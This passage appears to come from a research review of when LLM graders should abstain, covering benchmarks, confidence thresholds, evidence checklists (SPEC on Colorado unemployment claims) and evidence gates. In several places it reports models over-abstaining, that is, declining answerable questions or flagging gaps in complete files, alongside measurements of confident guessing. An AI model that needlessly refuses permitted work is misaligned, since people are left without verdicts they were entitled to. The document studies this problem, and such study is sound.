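The trained models could still answer the questions correctly, but they stopped doing so when they had the option to abstain. The last row matters most for teaching a grader when to abstain. The model was given pairs of examples, each with an undecidable question answered "unknown" and a version with enough context, answered correctly. Yet on the stereotype questions it declined nearly all the answerable versions as well as the undecidable ones. It would have scored almost perfectly on a test made only of undecidable questions.

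Training the model to prefer "unknown" over a stereotype caused option capture, and so did the examples in which the model declined by giving the letter of an option. When Rath mixed the formats of these examples, the habit disappeared, but the model also stopped abstaining on many questions where it had correctly abstained before training. A version distilled from a larger Mistral model, without examples of declining, chose the fifth option on 4% of the questions, so distillation was not the cause.

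Some small models overuse the "unknown" option without any such training. SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters chose it on 93% of a harder set of science questions, but its accuracy fell by only 23 points. It therefore can't have got more than about 30% right when it had only the four answers to choose from, and guessing would give 25%, so it mostly gave up guesses. The model trained to prefer "unknown" chose it on 87% of the same questions and lost 49 points, so it gave up many questions it could answer without guessing. Telling these cases apart requires also running each model without the option.

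### Needless abstention in larger models

The largest model Rath trained has 3.8 billion parameters. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) tested larger ones in *LIT-RAGBench*. They used 54 questions about invented companies, products and people so that no model could answer from memory. Each question came with at least eight passages, some related but useless. For another 60 questions, the researchers removed the supporting passages, made them contradict each other or cut them short. They told the models to say they could not answer if the evidence was missing. The models answered in Japanese and English, and the table combines the results for both languages.

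| Model | Right response when the evidence was inadequate (of 120) | Over-abstention rate (of 108) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 115 (95.8%) | 0.259 |
| GPT-5 | 110 (91.7%) | 0.065 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 101 (84.2%) | 0.046 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99 (82.5%) | 0.028 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 (71.7%) | 0.213 |

Claude Sonnet 4 abstained needlessly more than five times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also handled missing evidence best. Its caution may explain some of the needless abstentions, but GPT-5 handled missing evidence nearly as well with a quarter as many. Llama 3.1 8B did poorly on both measures.

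Claude also declined more of the 54 answerable questions in English (20) than in Japanese (8), although the English versions were translations with the same facts. Something other than the evidence must have caused the difference, as this view predicts. With so few questions, a handful of awkward translations could account for part of it.

About 80% of Claude's abstentions and 95% of Gemini's were correct, in line with the high precision that *AbstentionBench* reports. More than half the questions were undecidable, which raises these figures, but they are still too high for abstentions to carry no information. The PDF tests also support keeping the "cannot tell" option. Removing it would have turned GPT-4-Turbo's 34 correct abstentions into guesses, and the weaker graders used it too little. Overuse does occur in small models, in some larger models and on two-way logic problems, but it doesn't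 justify removing the option everywhere.

### A rule that decides which verdicts stand

An outside rule could decide when to abstain better than the grader does. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) develops one for models that judge which of two texts people would prefer, such as two summaries of the same post. The rule discards any verdict whose confidence score falls below a threshold.

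There are two obvious sources of confidence: the probability that the model assigns to its answer and a number that it states when asked. Both were far too high. For GPT-4-turbo, the average gap between confidence and actual agreement with people was about 0.22 on one dataset. Jung and colleagues instead showed the model five choices made by one human annotator, asked for its own choice, and repeated this with the examples of four other annotators. The confidence is the average probability of the winning answer,

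*c*(*x*) = max over *y* of (1/*N*) Σ *p*(*y* | *x*, examples from annotator *j*),

where *x* is the case, *y* is a possible verdict and *N* is the number of annotators. It is low when the simulated annotators disagree. The gap fell to 0.095.

To choose the threshold, Jung and colleagues used a *calibration set*, typically 500 cases that people had already judged. For any threshold, they could count how many of the accepted verdicts disagreed with the human ones. A low count may be luck, so they calculated an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, the highest rate that would still produce so few disagreements with a probability of at least δ. They then used *fixed-sequence testing*, starting from the strictest threshold, lowering it step by step, and stopping before the upper limit exceeded the permitted rate, α.

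A hypothetical calibration set shows how this works with α = 10% and δ = 0.1.

| Threshold | Verdicts accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 25 | 8.3% | 10.8% |

The procedure selects a threshold of 0.90. At 0.85 the observed rate is below 10%, but 300 cases are too few to rule out a true rate above 10%. The procedure stops at the first threshold that fails, so it can't keep trying looser ones until one passes by luck.

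If new cases come from the same population as the calibration set, this guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the accepted verdicts will agree with people at a rate of at least 1 − α. The guarantee does not depend on how good the model is, but the method throws out more verdicts when the model's confidence scores are poor.

To recover some of these, Jung and colleagues pass a rejected case to a stronger model. Mistral-7B judges first, then GPT-3.5 and finally GPT-4-turbo, each with its own threshold. The system abstains only if the last model's confidence is also below its threshold. On a set of summaries with a target of 90% agreement, the system met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, close to the 90% that δ = 0.1 is meant to guarantee. Accepting every GPT-4-turbo verdict with a confidence above 0.9 met the target in only 42% of splits. Choosing GPT-4-turbo's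 threshold from the observed rate, without the upper limit, met it in 47.5%.

The system judges fewer items when the required level of agreement is higher. The version of *Trust or Escalate* (2025) submitted to a machine learning conference reports that the system judged 96% of the summaries when the target was 70% agreement, 78% when it was 80%, 56% when it was 90% and 29% when it was 95%. An audit that required 95% agreement would leave most of its items undecided, at least with these old models. Better confidence scores would let the system judge more items. *SCOPE*, a related method with a similar limit on errors, gets its score by asking a model to compare the same two texts in both orders and combining the answers.

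### Fetching evidence before abstaining

A stronger model can't supply a missing document. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) therefore replaces the stronger model with a web search. A judging model decides, without seeing the official answer, whether another model's answer to a factual question is correct. It first judges from memory, and the system accepts the verdict if the model's uncertainty is below a threshold, *t*₁. Otherwise, the system searches the web, adds the results to the prompt and asks the model again. It accepts the second verdict if the uncertainty is below another threshold, *t*₂, and otherwise abstains.

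Badshah and colleagues set both thresholds using cases with known answers. They choose the pair that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the upper limit on the error rate below the permitted rate, α. They report that this gives higher coverage than judging with memory or search alone. With α at 20%, Qwen3-14B settled about 45% of the questions in one trivia set without any search.

The guarantee is weaker than the method's description suggests. Badshah and colleagues prove it for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the system picks the best of many pairs, and that pair may have done best by luck. They offer a stricter variant that divides δ by the number of pairs, but it needs much more data. With δ = 0.05 and a permitted error rate of 10%, a single pair needs at least 29 accepted cases without an error. With 10,000 pairs to choose from, each pair needs at least 116.

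The two-step system also puts the steps in the wrong order for an audit. A model that is confident from memory never looks for evidence, so the verdicts it settles first are all unsupported in the compliance sense, even when they are right. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) deals with the same difficulty when it withholds evidence from a fact-checker. It does not treat a verdict given without evidence as a clear-cut error, because models often know the answer anyway. An auditor who adopted the two-step system would have to make it read the file before the first verdict, and search for the missing document instead of searching the web at large.

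### What the guarantee leaves out

Agreement with people on similar cases does not show that a document contained the evidence. On the PFAS studies from Adam and colleagues, a grader that read nothing and always answered "low" would be wrong 8.2% of the time, and the upper bound on its error rate would be about 9.4%. If it reported full confidence, the rule would accept all its guesses when the maximum allowed error rate was 10%.

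The verdicts that Jung and colleagues' rule rejects do not necessarily lack evidence either. They found that people disagreed more about the cases their system abstained on. On average, 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer on those cases, compared with 90.2% on the accepted ones. That is a good result for judging preferences, but it suggests that the rule had found ambiguous cases rather than missing evidence.

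The condition that new cases resemble the calibration set also matters more in an audit. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on texts from some chatbots and judging texts from others, and the system still met its targets more than 90% of the time. The cases in an audit can change more abruptly. If someone calibrates a grader on complete PDFs and a new conversion program then starts dropping the image descriptions, the guarantee no longer covers the new cases.

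An auditor could extend the guarantee to missing evidence by putting undecidable cases in the calibration set and counting any pass or fail on them as an error. The limit would then apply to guesses and wrong verdicts together. The set would need about the same share of undecidable cases as the real workload, and the grader would have to be less confident on them. If 20% of cases are undecidable and the grader is just as confident on those as on the rest, at least 20% of the accepted verdicts are errors at every threshold. No threshold would then meet a limit of 10%, so the rule would reject every verdict.

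### Graders that share their mistakes

Passing uncertain cases to another model helps only if the other model is right where the first is wrong. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch tested this by comparing two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with fast, cheap language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Decision models are classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All the models graded the same 5,003 pairs of text and criterion, which included student essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies that people had already judged.

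Despite their different designs, the graders made many of the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 84 most confident errors on criteria with a rating scale and found that 96.0% of the three language models' 252 verdicts on them repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of these errors are open to dispute, because on the datasets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed.

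The overlap limits what escalation can achieve. Suppose Jev's confident verdicts stand and a language model handles the rest. This system beats the language model alone only through cases that Jev keeps and gets right but the language model would get wrong. On the rating-scale datasets, the best arrangement never had more than 14 such cases. With the cheap language models as backup, the system gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader, even with thresholds chosen on the test data. With more expensive models as backup, the largest gain over the best single grader of either price class was 1.7 points.

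These results don't contradict the guarantee in *Trust or Escalate*, because its thresholds depend on human judgments, not on the models' independence. Escalation also saved money, often more than half the cost of using the best language model. But agreement between graders is poor evidence that a verdict is right, and asking a similar model to check confident verdicts would catch few errors.

The study provides less evidence about abstention, since its accuracy figures leave out the cases on which a grader abstained. The language models ran in AutoRubric, a grading program whose instructions are to use "cannot assess" rarely. A version of Jev that could not abstain was significantly more accurate than the standard one on four of the seven rating-scale datasets, and not significantly less accurate on any. This is limited support for removing the option, because the comparison covers only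 cases that both versions graded, and the versions also read the rating scale differently. Rao and Callison-Burch did not run the standard version without the option.

The standard version rated whether a chatbot recovers from its errors in only 8 cases, although every criterion had at least 25. It probably abstained on the rest because those conversations had no errors to recover from. If so, forcing it to give a rating would have hidden a real "not present".

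### Training confidence to follow the evidence

An outside rule can catch guesses only if confidence drops when evidence is missing. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, tested this by giving models the same question with different parts of the evidence. Some questions required a chain of three facts, each from a different paragraph. Given the first two paragraphs but not the last, a model answered correctly only 6% of the time, yet its confidence that it had enough to answer was 0.71. Confidence rose with every useful paragraph, whether or not the question had become answerable. A rule with a threshold of 0.7 would have let nearly all those wrong answers through.

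Ordinary calibration doesn't rule this out. Suppose a grader is right 90% of the time on complete files and 50% of the time on files with the key page removed. If it reports a confidence of 0.7 on both, its confidence is correct on average but can't tell the files apart. Li and colleagues therefore add a requirement. When the evidence for a question changes from state *s* to state *t*, confidence should change as much as the chance of success:

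*c*(*t*) − *c*(*s*) ≈ *p*(*t*) − *p*(*s*),

where *c* is the confidence and *p* is the probability of a correct answer. They prove that the squared error of a confidence score splits into two parts: the error in each question's average, and the error in how confidence moves between versions of the same question. In the example, the first part is zero and the second is 0.04.

Their method, SuffiCE, trains a model to meet both requirements. For each version of a question, the researchers sampled ten answers and recorded the share that were correct. They then asked the model to choose between answering now and seeking more information, and trained its probability of choosing "answer" to match that share. In the chain example, confidence with the last paragraph missing fell from 0.71 to 0.16.

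A medical case shows the same change. A newborn's symptoms and X-ray suggest a blocked bowel, but only a biopsy can confirm the cause, Hirschsprung disease. Without the biopsy, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters was right in four of ten attempts. Its confidence was 0.99 before training and 0.51 after. With the biopsy, it was always right, and its confidence after training was 0.97.

Across four models and three datasets, the training reduced the mean squared error of the confidence scores by 20% to 60%. Models trained only on complete evidence did worse on every measure, because they learned which questions were hard but had no examples of missing evidence to learn from. A grader calibrated only on complete files is likely to have the same problem.

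One model can estimate confidence in another model's answers. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters learned to predict Kimi K2.6's success about as well as Kimi could predict its own. That favours an abstention rule outside the grader, since an auditor could train an open model to monitor a closed one. *Twin Worlds* (2026) ties abstention to the evidence by testing whether a model's output is consistent with the context it received.

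In SuffiCE, Li and colleagues count evidence as sufficient if the model tends to answer correctly from it, whether or not the necessary facts are there. This matters little for questions with free-text answers, because a model without the facts is usually wrong. It would cause trouble in an audit, because a pass-or-fail grader can often guess right without the facts, and training it on its own success rate would make it confident in whichever verdict is more common.

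Researchers would have to change the training target. They could score every pass or fail verdict on an undecidable case as an error, even when the guess was right, so that the target drops to zero when the evidence is removed.

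## The view that the grading procedure causes the guessing

SuffiCE requires retraining the model, which an organisation that rents its grader from a vendor usually can't do. The organisation can still change the grading procedure, which includes the instructions, the order of the steps and the checks around them. Some researchers think this procedure causes most guesses. They argue that a grader gives a conclusion when asked for one, but finds the gaps in the evidence if it first has to list what the rule requires and look for each item. For example, the benefits office has payslips for January, February and April but needs the claimant's income for March. A grader asked whether the claimant qualifies may answer "pass". If it first has to list "pay in March" and copy out the passage that shows the amount, it won't find one.

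If the grading procedure causes the guessing, a better procedure should raise abstention recall with the same model and files, without much change in the over-abstention rate. If both rise, the procedure has only made the grader more cautious, which a stricter confidence threshold could also do.

The wording of a question affects whether a model points out that evidence is missing. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) gives the example of a passage about the Normans that doesn't say how many settlements they had. A model asked for the number answered that the passage did not give it. When the question stated that there were 12 settlements with 400 inhabitants each and asked for the total population, the model answered 4,800 without objecting. Four models with 2 to 26 billion parameters flagged an unsupported premise 8 to 30 percentage points less often when they could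 use it to get an answer. A criterion can also contain an unsupported premise. For example, "Check that the March income on file is below $1,000" presupposes that the file has a March income.

### The Colorado unemployment cases

*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested the view on claims for unemployment insurance in Colorado. Workers who quit or were dismissed for misconduct may lose the benefit, depending on the circumstances. The state's labour department gave the researchers its internal training guides for adjudicators, the staff who decide claims. The researchers used these guides and Colorado law to write 250 questions. Of these, 44% contain every fact needed for a decision. The other 56% omit between one and four decisive facts, so the correct answer is "inconclusive", the paper's term for "cannot tell".

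The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents. Every system received the same statutes, regulations and guidance. The basic prompt told the system that it was an expert on Colorado unemployment law and asked for a "clear determination". It did not mention abstaining, but a second, more detailed prompt did.

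| System | Complete cases, basic prompt | Incomplete cases, basic prompt | Complete cases, detailed prompt | Incomplete cases, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | – | – |

Abstention recall, shown in the columns for incomplete cases, averaged 15% with the basic prompt, although all four systems did well on complete cases. The systems abstained more often when more facts were missing. Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM abstained in only 7% of cases with one fact missing, while GPT-5.2 abstained in 70% of cases with four missing. The systems guessed most when only one fact was missing, which is probably the more common problem in an office.

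Wrong guesses could do serious harm, since a wrongful denial leaves an unemployed person without income and a wrongful approval can create a debt that the agency later tries to collect. Sonnet 4.5 denied the benefit in 94 of 139 incomplete cases (68%), although none contained a disqualifying fact. It abstained in 8%, so it must have approved about a quarter. The balance between wrongful denials and wrongful approvals differed from model to model.

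The basic prompt makes these figures look worse than those from the PDF tests, in which every grader had "cannot tell" as an option. They are a fair measure of what an adjudicator gets by asking a plain question, but a weak baseline for judging a remedy, because some of the improvement from any better procedure will come from telling the model that it may abstain.

### Telling the grader to abstain

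The detailed prompt told the models to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing and to say what they needed. It also told them to identify each statutory requirement, check deadlines and thresholds, and apply the court decisions cited in the guide. To prevent needless abstentions over routine matters, it told them to assume that claimants were available for work and had earned enough to qualify unless the case stated otherwise.

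GPT-5.2 responded most strongly. Its abstention recall rose from 30% to 90%, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%. On these 250 questions, that is about 83 more correct abstentions and 19 fewer correct verdicts. The net effect on other sets depends on their share of incomplete cases. If all errors count the same, the prompt gains 0.60 correct answers per incomplete case and loses 0.17 per complete one, so it helps overall only if more than 0.17/(0.17 + 0.60), or 22%, of the cases are incomplete.

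Afane and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off between deciding and deferring. In the table, the trade-off is large only for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 lost two points on complete cases, which is about two questions. Sonnet 4.5 gained six points, but it still guessed on more than half of the incomplete cases after the prompt had told it not to.

The researchers also combined the detailed prompt with five established prompting techniques, all on GPT-5.2. *Chain-of-thought* prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, gave 87% on complete cases and 57% on incomplete ones. A debate between several copies of the model gave 76% and 49%. All five techniques made GPT-5.2 readier to decide and lowered its abstention recall from the high level it had with the detailed prompt alone, so more reasoning did not help it find gaps. When the researchers added general instructions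 to identify gaps, abstention recall rose to between 84% and 96%, but accuracy on complete cases fell to between 50% and 74% because the model reported gaps in complete files.

### A checklist before the verdict

The method that Afane and colleagues propose is SPEC, short for Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists. It treats a case as a set of facts, *F*, and takes a set of requirements, *R*, from the law and the guides. The gap is

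*G* = {*r* in *R* : *F* does not satisfy *r*},

and the system may decide only if *G* is empty. In practice only critical gaps block a decision, meaning those that a statute or court decision makes essential or that could change the outcome. Otherwise SPEC would hardly ever decide, because a guide lists many considerations that have no bearing on a given case.

A search step first copies the relevant passages word for word from the guides. Three *agents*, which are separate calls to a language model with different instructions, then work on the case. The first writes the checklist, the second checks the facts against it, and the third, a supervisor, reviews the result. Each receives the output of the earlier steps. Before the agents start, another model call reads the question and tailors their instructions to it.

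In one case from the paper, a claimant quit in May after the employer cut the hourly wage from $35 to $25. The employer called the cut permanent and cited budget constraints. The claimant left within a week, and similar jobs in the area pay $32 to $38. A model could easily answer "eligible", since the cut was 29% and took the wage well below the local rate.

Under SPEC's rules, the checklist agent lists required elements and considerations without assessing them. The two required elements are that the cut was unreasonable, and that the claimant objected to it and did not accept the new terms. The considerations are whether the cut applied to one person or to all workers in the same class, the state of the economy, the employer's finances, and whether colleagues in a similar position accepted the cut. The agent also copies a note that losing overtime or shift pay is not unreasonable unless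 the employer had guaranteed it.

The fact-checking agent marks each item on this list "satisfied" if it can quote the passage that satisfies it, and "unaddressed" otherwise. It can compare the new wage with the local rate because the case gives both numbers. It accepts the employer's budget constraints as fact because nothing contradicts them. The note on overtime is irrelevant. But the case does not mention whether other workers took the same cut, or whether the claimant objected before leaving.

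The supervisor then decides which of the open items matter. It might infer from the quick resignation that the claimant rejected the new terms. It is harder to infer whether the claimant objected to the employer or how the other workers were treated. If the supervisor considers either point decisive, SPEC returns "inconclusive" and lists the missing facts, so the adjudicator can ask the claimant and the employer about them.

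Two of SPEC's rules address mistakes that graders made in other tests. Under the first, an unstated fact remains unknown, so an agent may not conclude that something didn't happen because the file never mentions it. Under the second, a contradiction between the claimant and the employer on a decisive point counts as a gap. The models that filled in QUADAS-2 forms had picked one of two conflicting descriptions and argued from it.

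### How much the checklist contributes

With the detailed prompt, Sonnet 4.5 got 90% of complete cases right, but its abstention recall was only 44%. With SPEC, the same model got 89% right on both complete and incomplete cases. SPEC thus doubled abstention recall and lowered accuracy on complete cases by only about one percentage point, as the view predicts. Abstention recall with SPEC ranged from 83% to 100%, depending on how many facts were missing.

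The researchers also ran reduced versions of SPEC, which help to show where the gain comes from.

| Procedure | Complete cases | Incomplete cases |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 84% | 8% |
| Detailed prompt | 90% | 44% |
| One agent does all three steps | 83% | 75% |
| Two agents, with checklist and fact-checking merged | 85% | 73% |
| Two agents, with fact-checking and review merged | 85% | 70% |
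| Three agents with fixed instructions | 86% | 83% |
| Full SPEC | 89% | 89% |

A single agent that writes the checklist, checks it and reviews it reaches 75%, more than two-thirds of the way from 44% to 89%. For an office with a small budget, one well-structured prompt may be enough. Splitting the work between two agents did not improve on this, but splitting it among three did. Afane and colleagues conclude that the supervisor contributes most, because removing it caused the largest drop. But the three versions with fewer agents differ by at most five points, or about seven cases, which is too little to establish which agent matters most.

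The researchers tested SPEC on six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. With Gemini 3, it did well on complete cases but was less reliable at finding gaps. With GPT-5.2, it readily abstained on incomplete cases but was too cautious on complete ones. Each model had shown the same tendency with the detailed prompt, so the checklist did not remove the differences between them. The even balance at 89% was measured with SPEC and Sonnet 4.5, and an agency that changed its model would have to measure it again. SPEC also costs more than a single prompt because every case takes several model calls.

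### How far the Colorado result carries over

All 250 questions concern one benefit in one state, and the researchers created the gaps by removing facts from complete scenarios. They point out that in real files, information is often ambiguous rather than absent, and people may dispute whether a fact matters. The questions also suit SPEC particularly well because the researchers wrote them from the department's guides, and the checklist agent takes its items from the same guides. A withheld fact is likely to have its own line on the checklist. Someone grading alternative text has no manual listing every fact a good description depends on, so the same procedure could miss gaps there.

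Other researchers can test their own systems on the questions, which Afane and colleagues published with the code. They could not release the guides, so nobody outside the project can repeat the experiment exactly.

The share of incomplete cases also affects the comparison. Afane and colleagues argue that 56% is, if anything, low, because adjudicators in another study asked for more information in 87% of claims. In that study, *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) had eight Colorado adjudicators work on 200 old claims. All the claims had begun as resignations, and the researchers chose the sample partly by whether the department had originally sent follow-up questions. The 87% therefore doesn't describe the department's whole caseload, which includes undisputed layoffs that need little or no fact-finding.

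Even if 87% were typical, SPEC's lead would not grow over every alternative. GPT-5.2 with the detailed prompt would get 0.13 × 68% + 0.87 × 90% = 87% of cases right, against 89% for SPEC, so SPEC's lead over it would shrink from nine points to two. SPEC's lead over the basic prompts would grow, but an agency could get most of that improvement from the detailed prompt.

In many audits, most cases are complete. If 100 of 1,000 cases were incomplete, SPEC would abstain correctly on 89 of them and make about 99 errors on the other 900. If most of those errors were abstentions, roughly half of its "cannot tell" verdicts would be needless.

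SPEC's list of missing facts should also save adjudicators work, but this has not yet been shown. Magesh and colleagues tested a different tool, which suggested follow-up topics and drafted the questions. All eight adjudicators found it useful, but in a randomised comparison it saved them an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which could be due to chance. Expert reviewers who did not know which questionnaires had involved the tool showed no clear preference for those questionnaires.

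### Gates that run before the model

In SPEC, a language model judges whether the evidence is there. When evidence comes in known fields, an ordinary program can check for it and block the verdict if a field is empty. This step is an *evidence gate*. *FLOW-A11Y* (Fliti, Kokorina and colleagues, 2026) presents one for web accessibility criteria that depend on what happens while someone uses a page.

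One example is the park search on the US National Park Service's website. After searching for parks in California, a person who can't use a mouse has to move through the results with the keyboard, and the highlight marking the current position has to stay visible. A picture of the page before the search can't show whether the page meets these requirements. FLOW-A11Y therefore performs the task in a browser and records key presses, movements of the highlight, changes to the page and other events. For each of 45 criteria, a register lists which of these records a verdict requires. If nobody pressed a key during the task, the system marks the criterion on keyboard order "incomplete" without calling a language model. If the records show that a criterion doesn't apply, for instance because the pages contain no video, it gets "not applicable".

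A Gemini model grades the remaining criteria and must cite a specific record for every failure or warning. A program changes the result to "incomplete" if the cited record does not exist, and lowers a failure to a warning if the record is only indirect evidence. The system then assigns one of five levels.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Confirmed fail | The records show the violation directly |
| Probable violation | The evidence is strong but not fully direct |
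| Weak signal | The evidence is indirect and too thin for a failure |
| Insufficient evidence | The gate found that required records were missing |
| Not applicable | The criterion has no bearing on this task |

The middle levels show an auditor that there is some evidence of a problem, which a plain "cannot tell" would hide. The system has no level for passes and reports them as a separate status.

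FLOW-A11Y's verdicts matched the researchers' own in 45.6% of 765 task-criterion pairs, drawn from 17 tasks. It returned "incomplete" for 304 pairs (39.7%). The researchers had inspected the live websites and never used that label, so every abstention counted as an error. Many abstentions were probably correct given what the system had recorded. For example, it abstained on criteria about time limits because the tasks had not run in a way that would test them.

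Of the 304 abstentions, 237 were on criteria that the researchers had marked "not applicable". The gate could detect that a record was missing, but often could not determine whether the page lacked the feature or the task had failed to trigger it. The stripped PDF poses the same problem. The other 67 abstentions were on the 248 criteria that did apply, a rate of 27%.

The gate also doesn't make the remaining verdicts reliable. Only 12 of the 29 failures that the system reported were real, although all 29 cited a record that existed. Of the 31 real failures, the system caught 12 and passed 7. An earlier version without the full set of checks caught 73% of the real failures, compared with 39% here, but only 24% of the failures it reported were real. Because the two versions ran on partly different tasks, the checks may not account for the whole change.

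A gate can also be too strict. *LOGIC* (2026), a benchmark on design changes in aircraft electrical systems, applied a gate to three small open models. The gate prevented unsafe reports on ambiguous or underspecified requests, but it lowered coverage of answerable cases by 16 to 27 percentage points. In the harder part of the benchmark, the program found no support for 130 of the models' selections, but 31 of those were correct.

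Developers can train a gate instead of writing rules for it. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) trained BERT, a small text classifier, to recognise whether a clinical note contains the evidence needed to date an event. The classifier let through 148 of 150 intact notes and blocked 297 of 300 in which the researchers had removed or masked the evidence. A language model doing the same job let through 70% of the intact notes and blocked 84% of the altered ones.

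In the masking test, 579 of the notes were altered only by adding a notice, and the language model abstained on all of them. The other 421 had a masking token in the text, and the model abstained on only 21% of those. It apparently reacted to the notice more than to any gap in the note. BERT's near-perfect score should be treated with similar caution, because the classifiers that Qiu and colleagues trained had learned to recognise a standard phrase rather than missing evidence.

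### Requiring a quotation

A simpler procedure is to make the grader quote the passage that supports its verdict. A program can then check that the words occur in the document. *Show Your Work* (Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the abstracts of 200 cancer trials. The models had to say whether each trial accepted patients with localised cancer, metastatic cancer (which has spread to other parts of the body), both or neither, or answer "unclear". They classified each abstract three times without a quotation and three times with one. In three further runs, the models judged whether each quotation supported the label.

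| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "unclear", no quotation required | 13.8% | 0.2% | 3.8% |
| Answered "unclear", quotation required | 15.7% | 2.2% | 5.5% |
| Gave a quotation that matched the abstract exactly | 83.3% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Quotations that the judging models accepted as support | 74–79% | 48–59% | 67–74% |

The requirement made each model abstain about two percentage points more often. Accuracy did not change significantly for GPT-5.2 or Gemini, but Claude's fell from 78.5% to 72.5%. Nearly all the quotations were exact, but the judging models rejected between a fifth and a half of them as support for the label.

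Quotations suit criteria that something in the text can satisfy, but they are of little help when the verdict depends on something being absent. For example, the models often labelled a trial "metastatic" when it had accepted patients with either metastatic or localised cancer. An abstract that mentions patients with metastatic cancer supplies an exact quotation for that label, but the quotation can't show that the trial excluded everyone else. One of the human annotators had the same trouble. Of the nine trials on which the two annotators first disagreed, seven looked purely metastatic in the abstract, but the full article showed that they had also accepted patients with localised cancer.

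*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) found a similar difference between exact and adequate quotations in clinical answers. A judging model applied a strict and a lenient standard of support. Under the strict standard, quotations supported 36% of GPT-4.1-mini's claims, 79% of GPT-5-mini's and 62% of GPT-5.4-mini's. Under the lenient standard, the figure was above 87% for all three, so most of the quotations that failed the strict standard still gave the claim some support.

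Windisch and colleagues suggest keeping only verdicts whose quotations a judging model accepts and sending the rest to a person. This raised accuracy on the verdicts kept, but for Gemini it would discard about half of all verdicts. The judging model must also be good at spotting gaps. When Madiraju asked models whether an answer followed from a worked solution, they approved 78% to 99% of the solutions that had a necessary step deleted. A supervisor of the kind SPEC uses should therefore check each item on the checklist instead of just asking whether the conclusion follows.

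### Interviews that never mention the symptom

The clearest evidence against relying on quotations comes from *EVIDIAL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026), which examined interviews with people who might have depression. Benchmarks that use such interviews ask a model whether a person has a symptom and compare its answer with a score on a clinical questionnaire. If the interview never covered sleep, a model that answers "no sleep disturbance" still gets credit whenever the questionnaire agrees.

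Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens by grading the evidence for 2,744 pairs of person and symptom as absent, partial, conflicting or sufficient. A statement counted as evidence only if it was about the right person and period and the speaker didn't take it back. "My mother can't sleep at all" is not evidence about the speaker, and insomnia in college is not evidence if the questionnaire covers the past two weeks. The evidence was absent or partial for 82.8% of the pairs. Xu and colleagues produced the grades by statistically combining three language models' judgements, and the grades matched the consensus of human annotators in 76.5% of a sample of 120.

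The researchers then tested four procedures on 87 pairs, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5-mini and Qwen-plus. They measured the share of pairs in which the answer matched the questionnaire but the interview didn't sufficiently support it. This share was 48% to 49% with a direct question and the option to abstain. It was 47% to 54% when the procedure required a decisive quotation, with checks of person, period and scope. A *sufficiency gate*, in which the model abstains if it judges the interview insufficient, cut the share to between 21% and 40%. But it also reduced coverage to between 34.5% and 67.8%, from 79% to 95% with the direct question.

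The gate's benefit is smaller than it looks, because any abstention, even a random one, lowers a rate calculated over all pairs. The gate did not choose well which answers to block, since 69% to 78% of the correct answers it let through still lacked support, only a little below the 81% to 83% for the direct question. Its low coverage is not a fault in itself. If the 87 pairs resemble the full set, only about 17% have sufficient evidence, and a perfect gate would let through even fewer answers than this one did.

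One reason may be that language models judge this sort of evidence poorly. When Xu and colleagues altered interviews in controlled ways, for example by deleting the evidence or adding a retraction, people recognised the intended state in 80% to 92% of cases and individual models in 4% to 28%. The procedure also affected the models differently. When they had to list the evidence, grade it and abstain unless it was sufficient, GPT-5-mini abstained on 47% of the pairs and Gemini on 1%.

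This counts against the idea that a grader required to check for evidence will notice when it is missing. However, each model ran only once and all were cheap, so a stronger model might do better. The task also differs from the Colorado cases in a way that matters for a checklist. A file either shows whether an employer cut everyone's pay or it doesn't, but an interview may contain several hints about someone's mood, and the grader has to decide when they are enough evidence.

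### When more checking changes little

Requiring evidence can also remove correct verdicts. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, the rules that overturned poorly supported verdicts lowered accuracy on the AVeriTeC claims by six percentage points, to 65%.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* compared a procedure that combines quotations, separate roles and a fixed rule with a single model given the same evidence. In the procedure, one model looks for quotations that settle a claim, and another looks for counter-evidence. A program checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then judges what each quotation establishes, without knowing which side it was meant to help, and a program derives the verdict from the remaining quotations. Given the annotators' evidence, this procedure abstained on almost half of 300 claims and got 153 to 164 right, depending on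 which models filled the roles. A single model with 9 billion parameters got 186 right. Asking that model five times and taking the majority verdict got 196 right, with about as many model calls as the full procedure.

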